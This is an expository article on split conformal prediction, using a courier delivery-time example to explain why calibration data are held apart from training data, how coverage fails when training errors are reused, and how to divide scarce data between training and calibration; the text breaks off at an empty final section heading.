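# Why calibration data are kept separate from training data in finite-sample guarantees, and what this costs when data are scarce

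## Prediction sets, coverage and the calibration step

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that replace a model's single guess with a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance. The guarantee holds for any predictive model, any distribution of the data and any number of observations. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the general theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The most widely used version fits the model on one part of the data and uses a separate part, the calibration set, to decide how large the sets must be.

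Take a courier firm with a model that predicts delivery times. For one parcel the model's output is 45 minutes. The customer would like a range as well, and would like ranges of this kind to contain the true time in 90% of cases. The firm therefore picks a miscoverage level α, the probability it will accept of a range that misses the truth. Here α = 0.1, and the target coverage is 1−α = 0.9. Write X for what the firm knows about a case (distance, weight, time of day), Y for the answer it does not yet know, and C(X) for the range. The aim is

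P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this property marginal coverage. "Marginal" means that the probability averages over everything random in the procedure, including both the calibration data and the new case. The 90% is a long-run figure for the procedure and does not describe this parcel in particular. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites applied papers that mistakenly present the guarantee as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty.

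Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a range from zero to infinity always contains the true delivery time. It is harder to reach 90% coverage with ranges short enough to be useful, and without knowing how delivery times are distributed.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, known as inductive conformal prediction in the older literature, in 2002. The method needs a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For a model f that predicts a number, the usual score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.

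1. Divide the available observations at random into a training set and a calibration set of m points.
2. Fit the model on the training set alone, and settle the score.
3. Compute the score of each of the m calibration points, using its true answer.
4. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold. (If k is larger than m, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer.)
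5. For a new case, keep every candidate answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With the absolute error as score, step 5 gives the interval f(x) ± threshold. Its width is the same for every case, which suits the data badly if some deliveries are far harder to predict than others. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the common remedy of dividing the error by an estimate of the noise in similar cases, also made from the training set. The intervals are then wider where the estimated noise is high.

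The same five steps work when the answer is a category. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses the example of an image classifier that gives each possible label a probability. A label's score is one minus its probability. If the threshold is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. An easy image may get only one label, while a hard one may get several.

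### Nine calibration errors

Suppose the courier firm has kept back nine deliveries, and the model's absolute errors on them, in minutes, were 4, 1, 11, 6, 2, 19, 7, 3 and 9. Sorted, they are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 19. With m = 9 and α = 0.1, the position is k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth smallest error, 19 minutes. For the parcel with a prediction of 45 minutes, the interval runs from 26 to 64 minutes.

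For 80% coverage, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, which gives a threshold of 11 and an interval from 34 to 56. At 90% coverage, the interval's width depends only on the largest of the nine errors. If the prediction for that delivery had been off by 30 minutes, the interval would have run from 15 to 75.

If the new parcel is a delivery like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest, among the ten errors made up of its own and the nine already known. The interval misses only when the new error exceeds 19 minutes, which makes it the largest of the ten. That happens with probability one in ten, so 19 minutes gives 90% coverage. This calculation uses no facts about the model or traffic.

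### The rank argument in general

The phrase "a delivery like the others" refers to a precise condition called exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, so that every order of the same values is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely.

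Let S₁, …, Sₘ be the calibration scores and let S be the score of the new case at its true answer. Step 5 keeps the true answer exactly when S is no larger than the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal, and rank all m+1 of them from smallest to largest. If S has rank at most k, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold lies above it and the set contains the true answer. If S has rank k+1 or higher, at least k calibration scores lie below it, including the threshold, so the set misses the true answer. The set therefore contains the true answer exactly when S has rank at most k among all m+1 scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this equivalence the replacement lemma, because it replaces a comparison with the m calibration scores by a comparison among all m+1.

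If the m+1 scores are exchangeable, S is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to m+1. The probability of a rank no higher than k is then k/(m+1). Since k is (m+1)(1−α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than one,

1 − α ≤ k/(m+1) < 1 − α + 1/(m+1).

The left side is the guarantee, and the right side limits how far coverage can exceed the target. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues proved this upper bound in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2017) and described it as new; the lower bound goes back to Vovk. With the 500 or so calibration images that Angelopoulos and Bates suggest for their example, a 90% target gives coverage between 90% and 90.2%. With nine calibration points, the upper bound is ten percentage points above the target, and where coverage falls between the two bounds depends on rounding. At α = 0.1 no rounding is needed, so coverage is exactly 90%. At α =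 0.15 the position is ⌈8.5⌉ = 9, so the firm gets the same 19 minutes and 90% coverage, although it asked for 85%.

Ties between scores do not affect the lower bound on coverage, but they can push coverage above the upper bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess can be as large as the probability that the new score equals one of the others. If every score is identical, the set always contains the truth. Ties are rare when the scores are errors on a continuous scale, and breaking them at random restores the upper bound.

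The upper bound limits coverage but not interval width. A model with large errors will still have wide intervals, and the bound implies only that they are hardly wider than those errors require.

### Where the "+1" comes from

The corrected rule takes the calibration error at position ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉ in increasing order, while the uncorrected rule takes the one at position ⌈m(1−α)⌉, which 90% of the calibration errors do not exceed when α = 0.1. With nine calibration deliveries, both rules take the ninth error. With ten, the uncorrected rule still takes the ninth, and because the new delivery's error ranks among eleven, coverage is 9/11, or about 82%. The corrected rule takes position ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, and coverage is 10/11, or about 91%.

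The extra one is the new case, which is ranked along with the m calibration points. With 500 calibration points, leaving it out lowers coverage only slightly, from 451/501 (just over 90%) to 450/501 (89.8%).

Angelopoulos and colleagues also interpret the correction as a slightly stricter target. The share of calibration points that the sets miss is only an estimate of the true miss rate, so a threshold that just meets α on those points is a little too low. Split conformal prediction therefore requires the sets to miss at most α − (1−α)/m of the m calibration points. At α = 0.1, this limit is 0.01 for ten points, which allows no misses, and 0.0982 for 500 points, which allows 49 misses instead of the 50 allowed without the correction.

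The same prediction set can be built from p-values, which may be easier for readers who know significance tests. The p-value for the hypothesis that a candidate answer belongs with the calibration data is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's score, plus one, divided by m+1. The prediction set contains every candidate with a p-value above α. In the courier example, a time of 60 minutes has score 15. One calibration error is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/10 and the interval includes 60 minutes. A time of 70 minutes has score 25, which is larger than all nine errors. Its p-value is 1/10, which is not above α, so the interval excludes it.

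### What the argument needs

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the worst case, in which the score is pure noise and the prediction set is a random selection of answers, large enough to reach the target coverage but useless. A better model has smaller errors on the calibration points and therefore shorter intervals, as Lei and colleagues point out, but the coverage is the same. The guarantee also does not assume a particular form for the data's distribution, or a sample large enough for some approximation to become accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) reviews the method and likewise concludes that, with the predictor fixed, coverage depends on the scores being exchangeable and not on the model being correct.

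The guarantee requires only that the scores be exchangeable, and splitting the data ensures this. After step 2, the model is a fixed function with respect to the calibration points and the new case, and applying a fixed function to exchangeable observations gives exchangeable scores. This is the core of Barber's three-line proof in the tutorial slides *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*. The argument does not cover the training points, because the model has already adapted to them and its errors on them tend to be too small. Hullman and colleagues note that the training and calibration data may come from different distributions, so the courier firm could buy a model trained in another city and calibrate it on its own deliveries.

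Calibrating on summer deliveries does not guarantee 90% coverage in the snow. Barber's example of data that are not exchangeable is a time series in which each value depends on the ones before it. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) adds distribution shifts and adaptive data collection, where earlier results influence which observations come next. Without exchangeability the proof no longer applies, but coverage sometimes still holds, and *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) tries to explain why split conformal prediction is effective on such data. Some methods reweight the calibration scores to correct the mismatch, but this requires knowing the shift or the dependence, which is unknown for most time series.

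### The other meaning of calibration

In machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to a classifier's probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% chance turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. Many neural networks are poorly calibrated. The usual correction also uses data held out from training, and these are also called a "calibration set". One method sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the frequency of positives in its bin. Temperature scaling instead fits a simple curve, with one or two parameters, that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme.

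These methods change the probabilities, whereas the calibration step of conformal prediction leaves them as they are and sets a cut-off. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that if a classifier's probabilities were exactly right for every image, one could add labels from the most likely downwards until their total probability passed 90%, and no conformal threshold would be necessary. Real probabilities are off by unknown amounts, and the threshold compensates by changing the size of the sets. A calibrated probability can be used directly in a decision by weighing it against how serious each kind of mistake would be, whereas a prediction set, as Hullman and colleagues stress, does not show which of its members is more credible.

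Coverage and calibrated probabilities also differ in what finite data can guarantee. The rank argument gives marginal coverage for every distribution and every m. For calibrated probabilities, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that distribution-free guarantees are possible in some settings and impossible in others. Neither property makes a model informative. A classifier that gives every case the overall average rate is perfectly calibrated, much as a score of pure noise still yields valid sets. Practitioners often combine the two by applying temperature scaling first and computing the conformal scores from the adjusted probabilities.

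## The case for keeping calibration data separate

The rank argument requires that the new case and the calibration points all be equally likely to have the largest error. Points the model trained on break this condition. Training fits the model to their answers, including the random noise in them, so its errors on those points tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases. Barber stresses in tutorial slides that this gap appears even when the training data and the new cases come from the same distribution. A threshold taken from training errors is therefore too low, and the prediction sets miss the true answer more often than α allows.

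Calibrating on the training data lets a firm use every observation to fit its model. The firm computes the model's errors on those same observations, sorts them and takes the usual quantile as its threshold. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, call the result the "naive" interval and expect it to undercover in ordinary practice as well as in contrived examples.

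### How far a "90%" interval can fall short

Suppose the courier firm has n = 100 past deliveries and knows d = 30 facts about each, all scaled to behave as independent standard normal variables. The delivery time is a weighted sum of these facts plus normal noise with variance 1, where the unit of time is the standard deviation of the noise, say ten minutes. The firm estimates the 30 weights by least squares, choosing the weights that give the smallest sum of squared errors on the 100 deliveries. This setting is favorable to the firm because the linear model is correct and new deliveries come from the same source as old ones.

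Take the training errors first. The 100 noise terms form a vector with an expected squared length of 100, since each term contributes 1 on average. With 30 free weights, least squares can reproduce any pattern within a 30-dimensional subspace, so it reproduces the part of the noise that lies there as if it were signal. That part has an expected squared length of 30. The remaining 70 is spread over 100 deliveries, which gives the training errors an average variance of

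1 − d/n = 1 − 30/100 = 0.70.

*Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008) states that, for Gaussian data, the sum of squared training errors is exactly the noise variance times a chi-squared variable with n − d degrees of freedom, and that variable has mean 70 here.

A new delivery brings its own noise, with variance 1. It also suffers from the noise that the fit absorbed, because that noise pushed the 30 estimated weights away from their true values. If x holds the facts about the new delivery and X is the 100-by-30 table of facts about the old ones, the error has variance 1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Averaged over Gaussian features, this comes to

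1 + d/(n − d − 1) = 1 + 30/69 ≈ 1.43.

When a model fits noise in its training data, its errors on those data shrink and its errors on new data grow, so a threshold set from the training errors tends to be too low for the new ones.

A normal variable lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so the threshold from the training errors is about 1.645 × √0.70 ≈ 1.38. New errors have a standard deviation of √1.43 ≈ 1.20, so the interval contains the true time when the new error is within 1.38/1.20 = 1.15 standard deviations of zero, which happens about 75% of the time. In minutes, the firm would quote its prediction plus or minus 13.8 when it needed plus or minus 19.7, and the interval would miss the true time for one delivery in four instead of one in ten.

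The same calculation with 100 deliveries and other numbers of features gives:

| Features (d) | Variance of training errors | Variance of new-case errors | Coverage of the "90%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 86% |
| 30 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 59% |

If the firm instead fitted the model on 50 deliveries and calibrated on the other 50, the threshold would be the 46th smallest of the 50 calibration errors, and coverage would be 46/51, or 90.2%, in every row.

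How much coverage the shortcut loses depends on the number of features relative to the number of observations. With 10,000 deliveries and 30 features, the two variances are 0.997 and 1.003, and the interval from training errors covers 89.9% of new cases. A firm with that much data loses almost nothing by taking the shortcut, but it also has plenty of data to set aside. The shortcut loses the most coverage when observations are scarce, which is when people most want to use it.

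Statisticians also encountered this problem outside conformal prediction. *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* (2020) describes an early method that builds prediction intervals by resampling the errors of a fitted regression, and notes that it typically undercovers in finite samples. Politis proposed instead resampling errors that are each computed at a point left out of the fit.

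### Why the ranks are no longer uniform

The rank argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, and training scores break this assumption. The model was fitted to the training deliveries but not to the new one, which is also why training errors are small. If the firm swapped a training delivery with the new one and fitted again, it would get a different model and different scores, so the new score need not be equally likely to hold each rank. In the example with 30 features, the new error exceeds the threshold about 25% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Swapping a calibration delivery with a new one does not change the model, because it was fitted to neither.

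Exchangeability can fail even when no model has overfitted. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) considers procedures with several stages, each of which sets a threshold and passes on only the cases that score at or below it. Suppose the scores are fixed in advance and the same calibration cases serve at every stage. The calibration case that sets the threshold always survives, whereas the new case survives only if its score is low enough, so the surviving calibration cases and the new case are no longer exchangeable. For fixed scores without ties, the remedy is to keep only the calibration cases strictly below the threshold, which drops the one that set it. If the scores are refitted between stages on calibration cases already seen, overfitting can also give those cases unusually small scores.

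### An interval that never covers

Someone who knows the size of the bias can correct for it. In the least-squares example, the firm could widen its intervals by 43% and be roughly right. But that figure depends on the features being Gaussian, the model being linear and the fit being plain least squares. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a neural network trained on data of unknown distribution.

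Barber and colleagues proved that no such correction can work for every algorithm and distribution. For any sample size n of at least 2 and any miscoverage level α of at least 1/(n+1), there is a data distribution and a learning algorithm for which the interval from training errors covers the true answer with probability zero. For smaller α, the threshold would be infinite. The result holds even if the user adds a fixed safety margin to both ends of the interval, however large, because one can choose the algorithm after the margin.

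In their construction, the true answer is always 0 and the single feature is normally distributed, so no two cases share a value. The algorithm memorises its training set, predicting 0 for any feature value it has seen and a large number for any other. With n = 100 and a safety margin of 1, that number can be 200. All 100 training errors are 0, so the threshold is 0, and the interval for a new case runs from 199 to 201, which never contains the true answer.

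Barber and colleagues let the large number grow with the size of the training set, so the same algorithm trained on 50 of the points predicts 100 for any case outside those 50. The other 50 points all have an error of exactly 100, so the threshold is 100 and the split conformal interval runs from 0 to 200. This interval is nearly useless, but it always contains the truth, and its width reflects how poorly the model predicts.

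A theorem of this kind rules out a universal guarantee but does not imply that any particular method in common use will fail badly. The memorising algorithm makes absurd predictions and no one would choose it, but many respectable models have similar training errors. Least squares with at least as many features as observations can match all its training answers exactly, since it has a free weight for every equation. A nearest-neighbour method that copies the answer of the closest training point also has zero training error, because each training point is its own closest neighbour. In both cases, an interval built from training errors has zero width, and with continuous answers it has zero coverage.

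Barber and colleagues saw this in simulations that used the set-up of the worked example and raised the number of features from 5 to 200. The intervals from training errors undercovered more as features were added, and from 100 features onwards they had no width and no coverage. Barber and colleagues also cite research showing that least squares predicts well again once the features far outnumber the observations, when the fit takes the smallest weights that match the data. A model that fits its training data perfectly has zero training errors whether it predicts well or badly, so those errors carry no information about how wide its intervals should be.

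The same thing happens in classification. If a network gives nearly every training image's true label a probability above 0.999, calibrating on the training images gives a threshold of about 0.001, and the set for a new image will contain only labels with a probability of at least about 0.999. Coverage then cannot exceed the share of new images whose true label gets a probability that high.

### Mixing a little training data into the calibration set

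Practitioners short of data may be tempted to use some of their observations for both training and calibration. Bellotti and Fang (2024), in *Investigating Data Usage for Inductive Conformal Predictors*, tested how much overlap the method tolerates. They used a public data set of forest patches, each 30 metres square. The task was to use features such as slope, elevation and soil to predict which of seven tree species dominates each patch. The model was a small neural network, and the score depended on the probability it gave to the true species.

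In the main experiment they took 2,000 examples, put some number of them, from none to all, in both the training set and the calibration set, and divided the rest equally between the two. Each set had 1,000 examples with no overlap, 1,125 with an overlap of 250, and the same 2,000 with complete overlap. They measured coverage on 5,329 further examples at target levels from 20% to 99%, and repeated the procedure 200 times for each overlap.

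The prediction sets shrank quickly as the overlap grew, as practitioners hope, but coverage fell below the target almost as quickly. The shortfall was already visible at an overlap of 250, though at the 99% level it became evident only when the overlap exceeded 750. Bellotti and Fang say coverage fell because a shared example is bound to conform with itself, since the network has already trained on it. Their measurements support this explanation, as the average probability that the network gave to the true species of calibration examples rose steadily with the overlap. The calibration set therefore made the network look better than it was, and the prediction sets came out too small.

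They suggest that the method may be more robust to overlap at high confidence levels. Part of that robustness may be arithmetic. Let s of the m calibration points be shared and f = m − s be fresh. In the worst case, every shared point scores below the threshold, so all the points above it are fresh. The fresh points and the new case are still exchangeable, and ranking the new case among them alone shows that coverage is at least (k − s)/(f + 1), where k is the usual position of the threshold. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* gives a worst-case coverage of the same form. With an overlap of 250, coverage is at least 87.2% at the 90% level and 98.7% at the 99% level. With an overlap of 750, the lower bounds are 78.1% and 97.9%. The share of misses can grow by about the same factor at both levels. But with an overlap of 750, coverage falls by at most about one percentage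 point at the 99% level and about twelve at the 90% level, so the loss at the 99% level is much harder to see on a graph. A user who chose 99% because misses have serious consequences may care more about the factor by which misses grow than about the drop in percentage points.

The formula also fits a second experiment, in which Bellotti and Fang kept the overlap at 250 and let the training and calibration sets grow to as many as 6,500 examples each. They found little sign of undercoverage, which is consistent with the formula's worst case of 89.6% coverage at the 90% level for the largest sets. They add that an overlap small enough to be harmless is also too small to improve the model, which leaves little reason to overlap the sets.

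These results come from one data set and one kind of network. Bellotti and Fang balanced the seven species artificially, and they leave regression and unbalanced classes to later work. They consider the choice of model unimportant for their question, which is doubtful, because in the least-squares example the shortfall depends almost entirely on the number of weights per observation. Their network had about 7,300 weights and at most 2,000 training examples, so it had ample room to memorise. A simpler model on the same data might have tolerated more overlap, though the direction of the effect would be the same.

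### Separation in practice, and where it came from

Training errors mislead by an amount nobody can bound without knowing the model and the data. With separate calibration data, that amount doesn't matter. The firm can try ten kinds of model, drop features or stop the fit early, as long as it doesn't use the calibration deliveries to do so. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, this split method has practical advantages over full conformal prediction, which refits the model with each candidate answer for the new case included in the training data. The split method fits the model once and accepts any pretrained score, whereas full conformal prediction needs a score that does not depend on the order of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues say people use the split method more often for this reason.

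Some users can only calibrate on separate data. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) describes organisations that, because of data protection rules, release a trained model without any of the data used to build it. Recipients cannot refit the model, so they cannot use methods that depend on refitting. They can still calibrate it on labelled cases of their own, if they have any.

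MAPIE's *Split and Cross Conformalization*, a guide to a Python library for conformal prediction, divides data into a training set for fitting the model and tuning its settings, a calibration set that must play no part in fitting or selecting the model, and a test set used only for a final check. Its example splits the observations 60/20/20. The guide describes the split method as the usual starting point when there are enough data to hold some back. When there are too few, it recommends a form of cross-validation, which still scores each observation with a model that was not trained on it.

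Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues introduced the split in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002) to save computation, not to prevent overfitting. Existing conformal methods already had valid coverage, but they restarted all their computations for every new case. With the split, the model needed fitting only once. They described the gain in speed as massive and the loss in interval quality as "not too serious".

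Their figures are for house prices in Boston, which ranged from $5,000 to $50,000. There were 382 training examples and 99 calibration examples, so the position of the threshold needs no rounding at the 90%, 95% or 99% level. At the 90% level, the median interval from the split method was $9,500 wide, against $7,500 for the better of two existing methods that did not split the data. At 95%, the widths were $11,800 and $9,300. At 99%, the split method gave the narrower interval, at $15,600 against $18,800. The authors accepted wider intervals at the 90% and 95% levels in exchange for speed, but a reader with a small data set and a fast model might have preferred not to split.

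Several recent papers nevertheless treat separate calibration data as a requirement. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls the independence that splitting provides "essential" to the finite-sample guarantee. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating classifiers, says its users need a new, unseen calibration set "as for any other conformal method". Both statements are reasonable for split conformal prediction but too strong for conformal prediction in general, since full conformal prediction trains and calibrates on the same data.

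Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the proof does not need independence, only that the calibration points and the new case be exchangeable given the training set. This holds whenever all the data, including the new case, were exchangeable before they were divided. Papadopoulos and colleagues noted in 2002 that a point's score may depend only on the point itself, the training set, and the calibration points together with the new case, provided that their order does not matter. A model fitted to the calibration points without the new case breaks this condition, which is why intervals from training errors and from overlapping sets fall short of their stated coverage. A model fitted to all of these points, including the new case, can satisfy it. Keeping the calibration data separate is therefore sufficient for the rank argument, but the argument does not show that it is necessary.

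## What separate calibration data cost when samples are few

A firm with 10,000 past deliveries can set aside 1,000 for calibration with little effect on its model, but a firm with 100 loses training data it needs with every delivery it holds back. The coverage guarantee holds however the firm divides its data, though having few deliveries makes the prediction intervals wider. A small calibration set makes the threshold crude and a small training set makes the model worse, so moving deliveries from one set to the other eases one problem and worsens the other.

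### The smallest calibration set that works

The interval is finite only if the threshold's position, k = ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉, does not exceed m. This requires (m+1)(1−α) ≤ m, which rearranges to

m ≥ 1/α − 1.

A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration points to guarantee 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With eight points, the new error would be the largest of the nine with probability 1/9, about 11%. Even an interval that extends as far as the largest calibration error would then miss more often than the 10% allowed at 90% coverage, and the ranks of the errors give no basis for choosing a wider finite interval.

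To get 99% coverage, a firm with 100 deliveries would have to calibrate on 99 of them and train on one. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that regulators often require very high confidence for floods and financial losses, and that calibration sets tend to be small because calibration data cannot also be used for fitting.

For the guarantee to hold within groups, each group must meet the minimum separately. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, predict how brain volumes linked to Alzheimer's disease change over time, and calibrate separately by sex, race, diagnosis and other traits. They have 414 calibration subjects. About 4% of their cohort is Asian, so the calibration set would include about 16 Asian subjects, enough for a 90% interval but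 not a 95% one. It would also include about 30 people with two copies of the risk gene APOE4, far fewer than the 99 needed for a 99% interval.

Some researchers skip calibration. In *ConfEviSurrogate*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to imitate physical simulations that take a lot of computing. They had only 90 runs of an ocean model, so they left out the conformal step and used 70 runs for training and 20 for testing. For a cosmology simulation they did calibrate, and used more runs for calibration (200) than for training (128).

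### Rounding just above the minimum

Because k is a whole number, average coverage k/(m+1) rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the calibration set grows. The table shows this for a 90% target. Its last column gives the average threshold, in standard deviations of the error, when errors are normally distributed. If that distribution were known exactly, the threshold would be 1.645.

| Calibration points (m) | Position of the threshold (k) | Average coverage | Average threshold |
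|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 (does not exist) | 100% | infinite |
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 1.83 |
| 18 | 18 | 94.7% | 2.13 |
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 1.74 |
| 28 | 27 | 93.1% | 1.91 |
| 29 | 27 | 90.0% | 1.70 |
| 98 | 90 | 90.9% | 1.71 |
| 99 | 90 | 90.0% | 1.66 |

At 90% coverage, going from 18 to 19 calibration points shortens the average interval by 18%. A firm with 18 calibration points would do better on average to calibrate on nine of them and train on the rest. It can avoid this problem by choosing the number of calibration points m so that m+1 is a multiple of 1/α, where α is the allowed miscoverage rate. Suitable values are 9, 19, 29 and so on for 90% coverage, and 19, 39, 59 and so on for 95%.

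Rounding explains only part of the excess, since the average threshold is above 1.645 even where coverage is exactly 90%. The threshold varies from one calibration sample to another, and because errors are sparser in the tail, a threshold that is too high tends to be off by more than one that is too low. This adds about 12% to the width with nine calibration points and about 1% with 99.

All these coverage figures are averages, and when m is small, the coverage of the one predictor a firm uses can differ substantially from them. For that reason, *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 calibration points at a 90% target, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a different quantile level for small calibration sets.

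### A model trained on half the data

The loss from a weaker model can be much larger. In the running example, a least-squares model with 30 features was trained on all 100 deliveries. Its errors on new deliveries had a variance of 1 + d/(n − d − 1) = 1 + 30/69 ≈ 1.43, and a 90% interval needed ±19.7 minutes. With 50 training deliveries, the variance is 1 + 30/19 ≈ 2.58. The standard deviation rises from 1.20 to 1.61, and the interval widens by about a third, to ±26.4 minutes. Halving the data more than tripled the part of the variance that comes from estimating the weights, from 0.43 to 1.58, because estimating 30 weights uses up most of the information in 50 deliveries. With five features, the same halving would widen the intervals by only 3%.

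These figures assume that the firm knows the right threshold. Estimating it from the other 50 deliveries brings the average to about ±27.1 minutes, 38% wider than ±19.7. The firm can also split its data unevenly. The next table combines the two effects for several divisions of the 100 deliveries, all with an average coverage of exactly 90%. The half-width, in minutes, is roughly the product of the two columns before it.

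| Training | Calibration | Standard deviation of new errors | Average threshold, in those units | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 1.58 | 1.68 | 26.6 |
| 61 | 39 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 23.9 |
| 71 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 22.6 |
| 81 | 19 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 22.0 |
| 91 | 9 | 1.22 | 1.83 | 22.5 |

The best of these divisions keeps 19 deliveries for calibration and makes the interval about 11% wider. Keeping anywhere from 9 to 29 does nearly as well on average, although with nine the width depends on a single delivery and will vary a lot from sample to sample.

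Scores that adapt to the difficulty of each case place more demands on the training set, because the firm must use it to estimate the noise level as well as the prediction. *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity* (2024) compares such scores with the plain absolute error on small data sets, and describes the behaviour of adaptive scores with limited data as little explored.

### What the theory implies about the split

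In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues work out this trade-off for regression models in general. They assume that the answer is an unknown function f of the features plus noise, with the same smooth noise distribution for every case. For symmetric noise, n₁ training points and m calibration points, the expected length of the interval is approximately

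2q(μ) + 2G·E[(f̂ − f)²] + σ²q″(μ).

Here q(p) is the size that a fraction p of the noise terms do not exceed, μ = k/(m+1) is the average coverage, and σ² = μ(1−μ)/(m+2) is the variance of the coverage between calibration sets. The first term is the length if f were known exactly, and it exceeds the ideal 2q(1−α) only because of rounding. The second is the length added by the model's squared error. G measures how steeply the noise density falls at the threshold, and for standard normal noise it is half the threshold. The third is the length added by the randomness of the threshold, where q″ measures how sharply q curves upwards in the tail.

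The formula becomes exact only as both sets grow. For the firm that trains on 50 deliveries, it gives a penalty for the model's error of 79% of the ideal width, but the true figure is about 61%. It is more useful for showing how the best split changes with the model and the sample size.

For least squares, the squared error is d/(n₁ − d − 1), which shrinks like 1/n₁, while the calibration terms shrink like 1/m. Das and colleagues conclude that n₁ and m should be of the same order, meaning that the best share for training stays fixed as the data grow, though it need not be a half. In their simulations with five features and 100 to 2,000 observations, roughly equal halves gave the shortest intervals. With normal noise, a 90% target and m chosen to avoid rounding, minimising the formula amounts to minimising 1.645d/n₁ + 3.48/m, which gives n₁/m ≈ 0.69√d. This ratio puts 61% of the data in training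 with five features and 79% with 30, close to the best row of the table above.

More flexible models need a larger share of the data for training because their error shrinks more slowly. Kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the outcomes of similar cases, and with n₁ training cases and d features its squared error shrinks like n₁ to the power −4/(4+d). For this error to be of the same order as 1/m, where m is the number of calibration cases, n₁ must be of order m^(1+d/4), or m^(9/4) with five features. The calibration share therefore falls as the sample grows. For neural networks, theory gives only an upper bound on the error, and the exponent depends on how smooth the unknown function is.

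Making the two costs equal in order does not necessarily minimise their sum. For kernel regression with five features, the sum is smallest when m grows like n₁ to the power 0.72, whereas the balancing rule has m growing like n₁ to the power 0.44. The calibration share falls in both cases, but more slowly at the true minimum. Das and colleagues also consider users who want the length to be stable as well as short. For least squares, their rule then makes n₁ only of order √m, because adding calibration points is the main way to stabilise the threshold.

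### Estimating the best split from the data

The constants in these rules depend on the noise and the unknown function, so Das and colleagues estimate them by trial on small subsets:

1. Divide the data at random into several subsets of ℓ observations each (five or ten, if the data allow).
2. Within each subset, try training shares such as 0.4, 0.5 and so on up to 0.9. Fit and calibrate for each, and keep the share that gives the shortest interval.
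3. Average the winning shares.
4. Convert the average to the full sample size n, using the relation n₁ ∝ m^b with the exponent b for that kind of model.

For kernel regression with five features, subsets of 300 gave a best share of about 0.75, which step 4 converts to 0.91 for 2,000 observations. For neural networks, subsets of 100 gave 0.6, which becomes 0.93 for 2,000. On a data set of concrete strengths with 824 observations for training and calibration, four subsets of 206 gave 0.66, which becomes 0.88. Each prediction was close to the share that gave the shortest intervals on the full data. True minimisation would convert 0.75 to about 0.84 instead of 0.91, but interval length changes so slowly near its minimum that the simulations may not distinguish the two rules well. The test on the concrete data is also weaker because its exponent of 5 was chosen heuristically.

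The procedure saves computing time on large data sets but does little for a firm with 100 deliveries. If the firm split them into five subsets of 20, a training share of 0.6 would leave eight calibration points per subset, and every interval would be infinite at that share or any higher one. The procedure also measures interval lengths on observations later used for calibration, so the chosen share depends slightly on the calibration scores. A firm that wants the rank argument to hold strictly has to fix the share beforehand.

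When noise is skewed, an interval can set its upper and lower ends from separate thresholds, each with half of α. Das and colleagues show that a constant bias in the model then no longer lengthens the interval, because it shifts both ends equally. But separate thresholds raise the minimum number of calibration points to 2/α − 1, so a 90% interval needs 19 instead of 9.

### Rules of thumb

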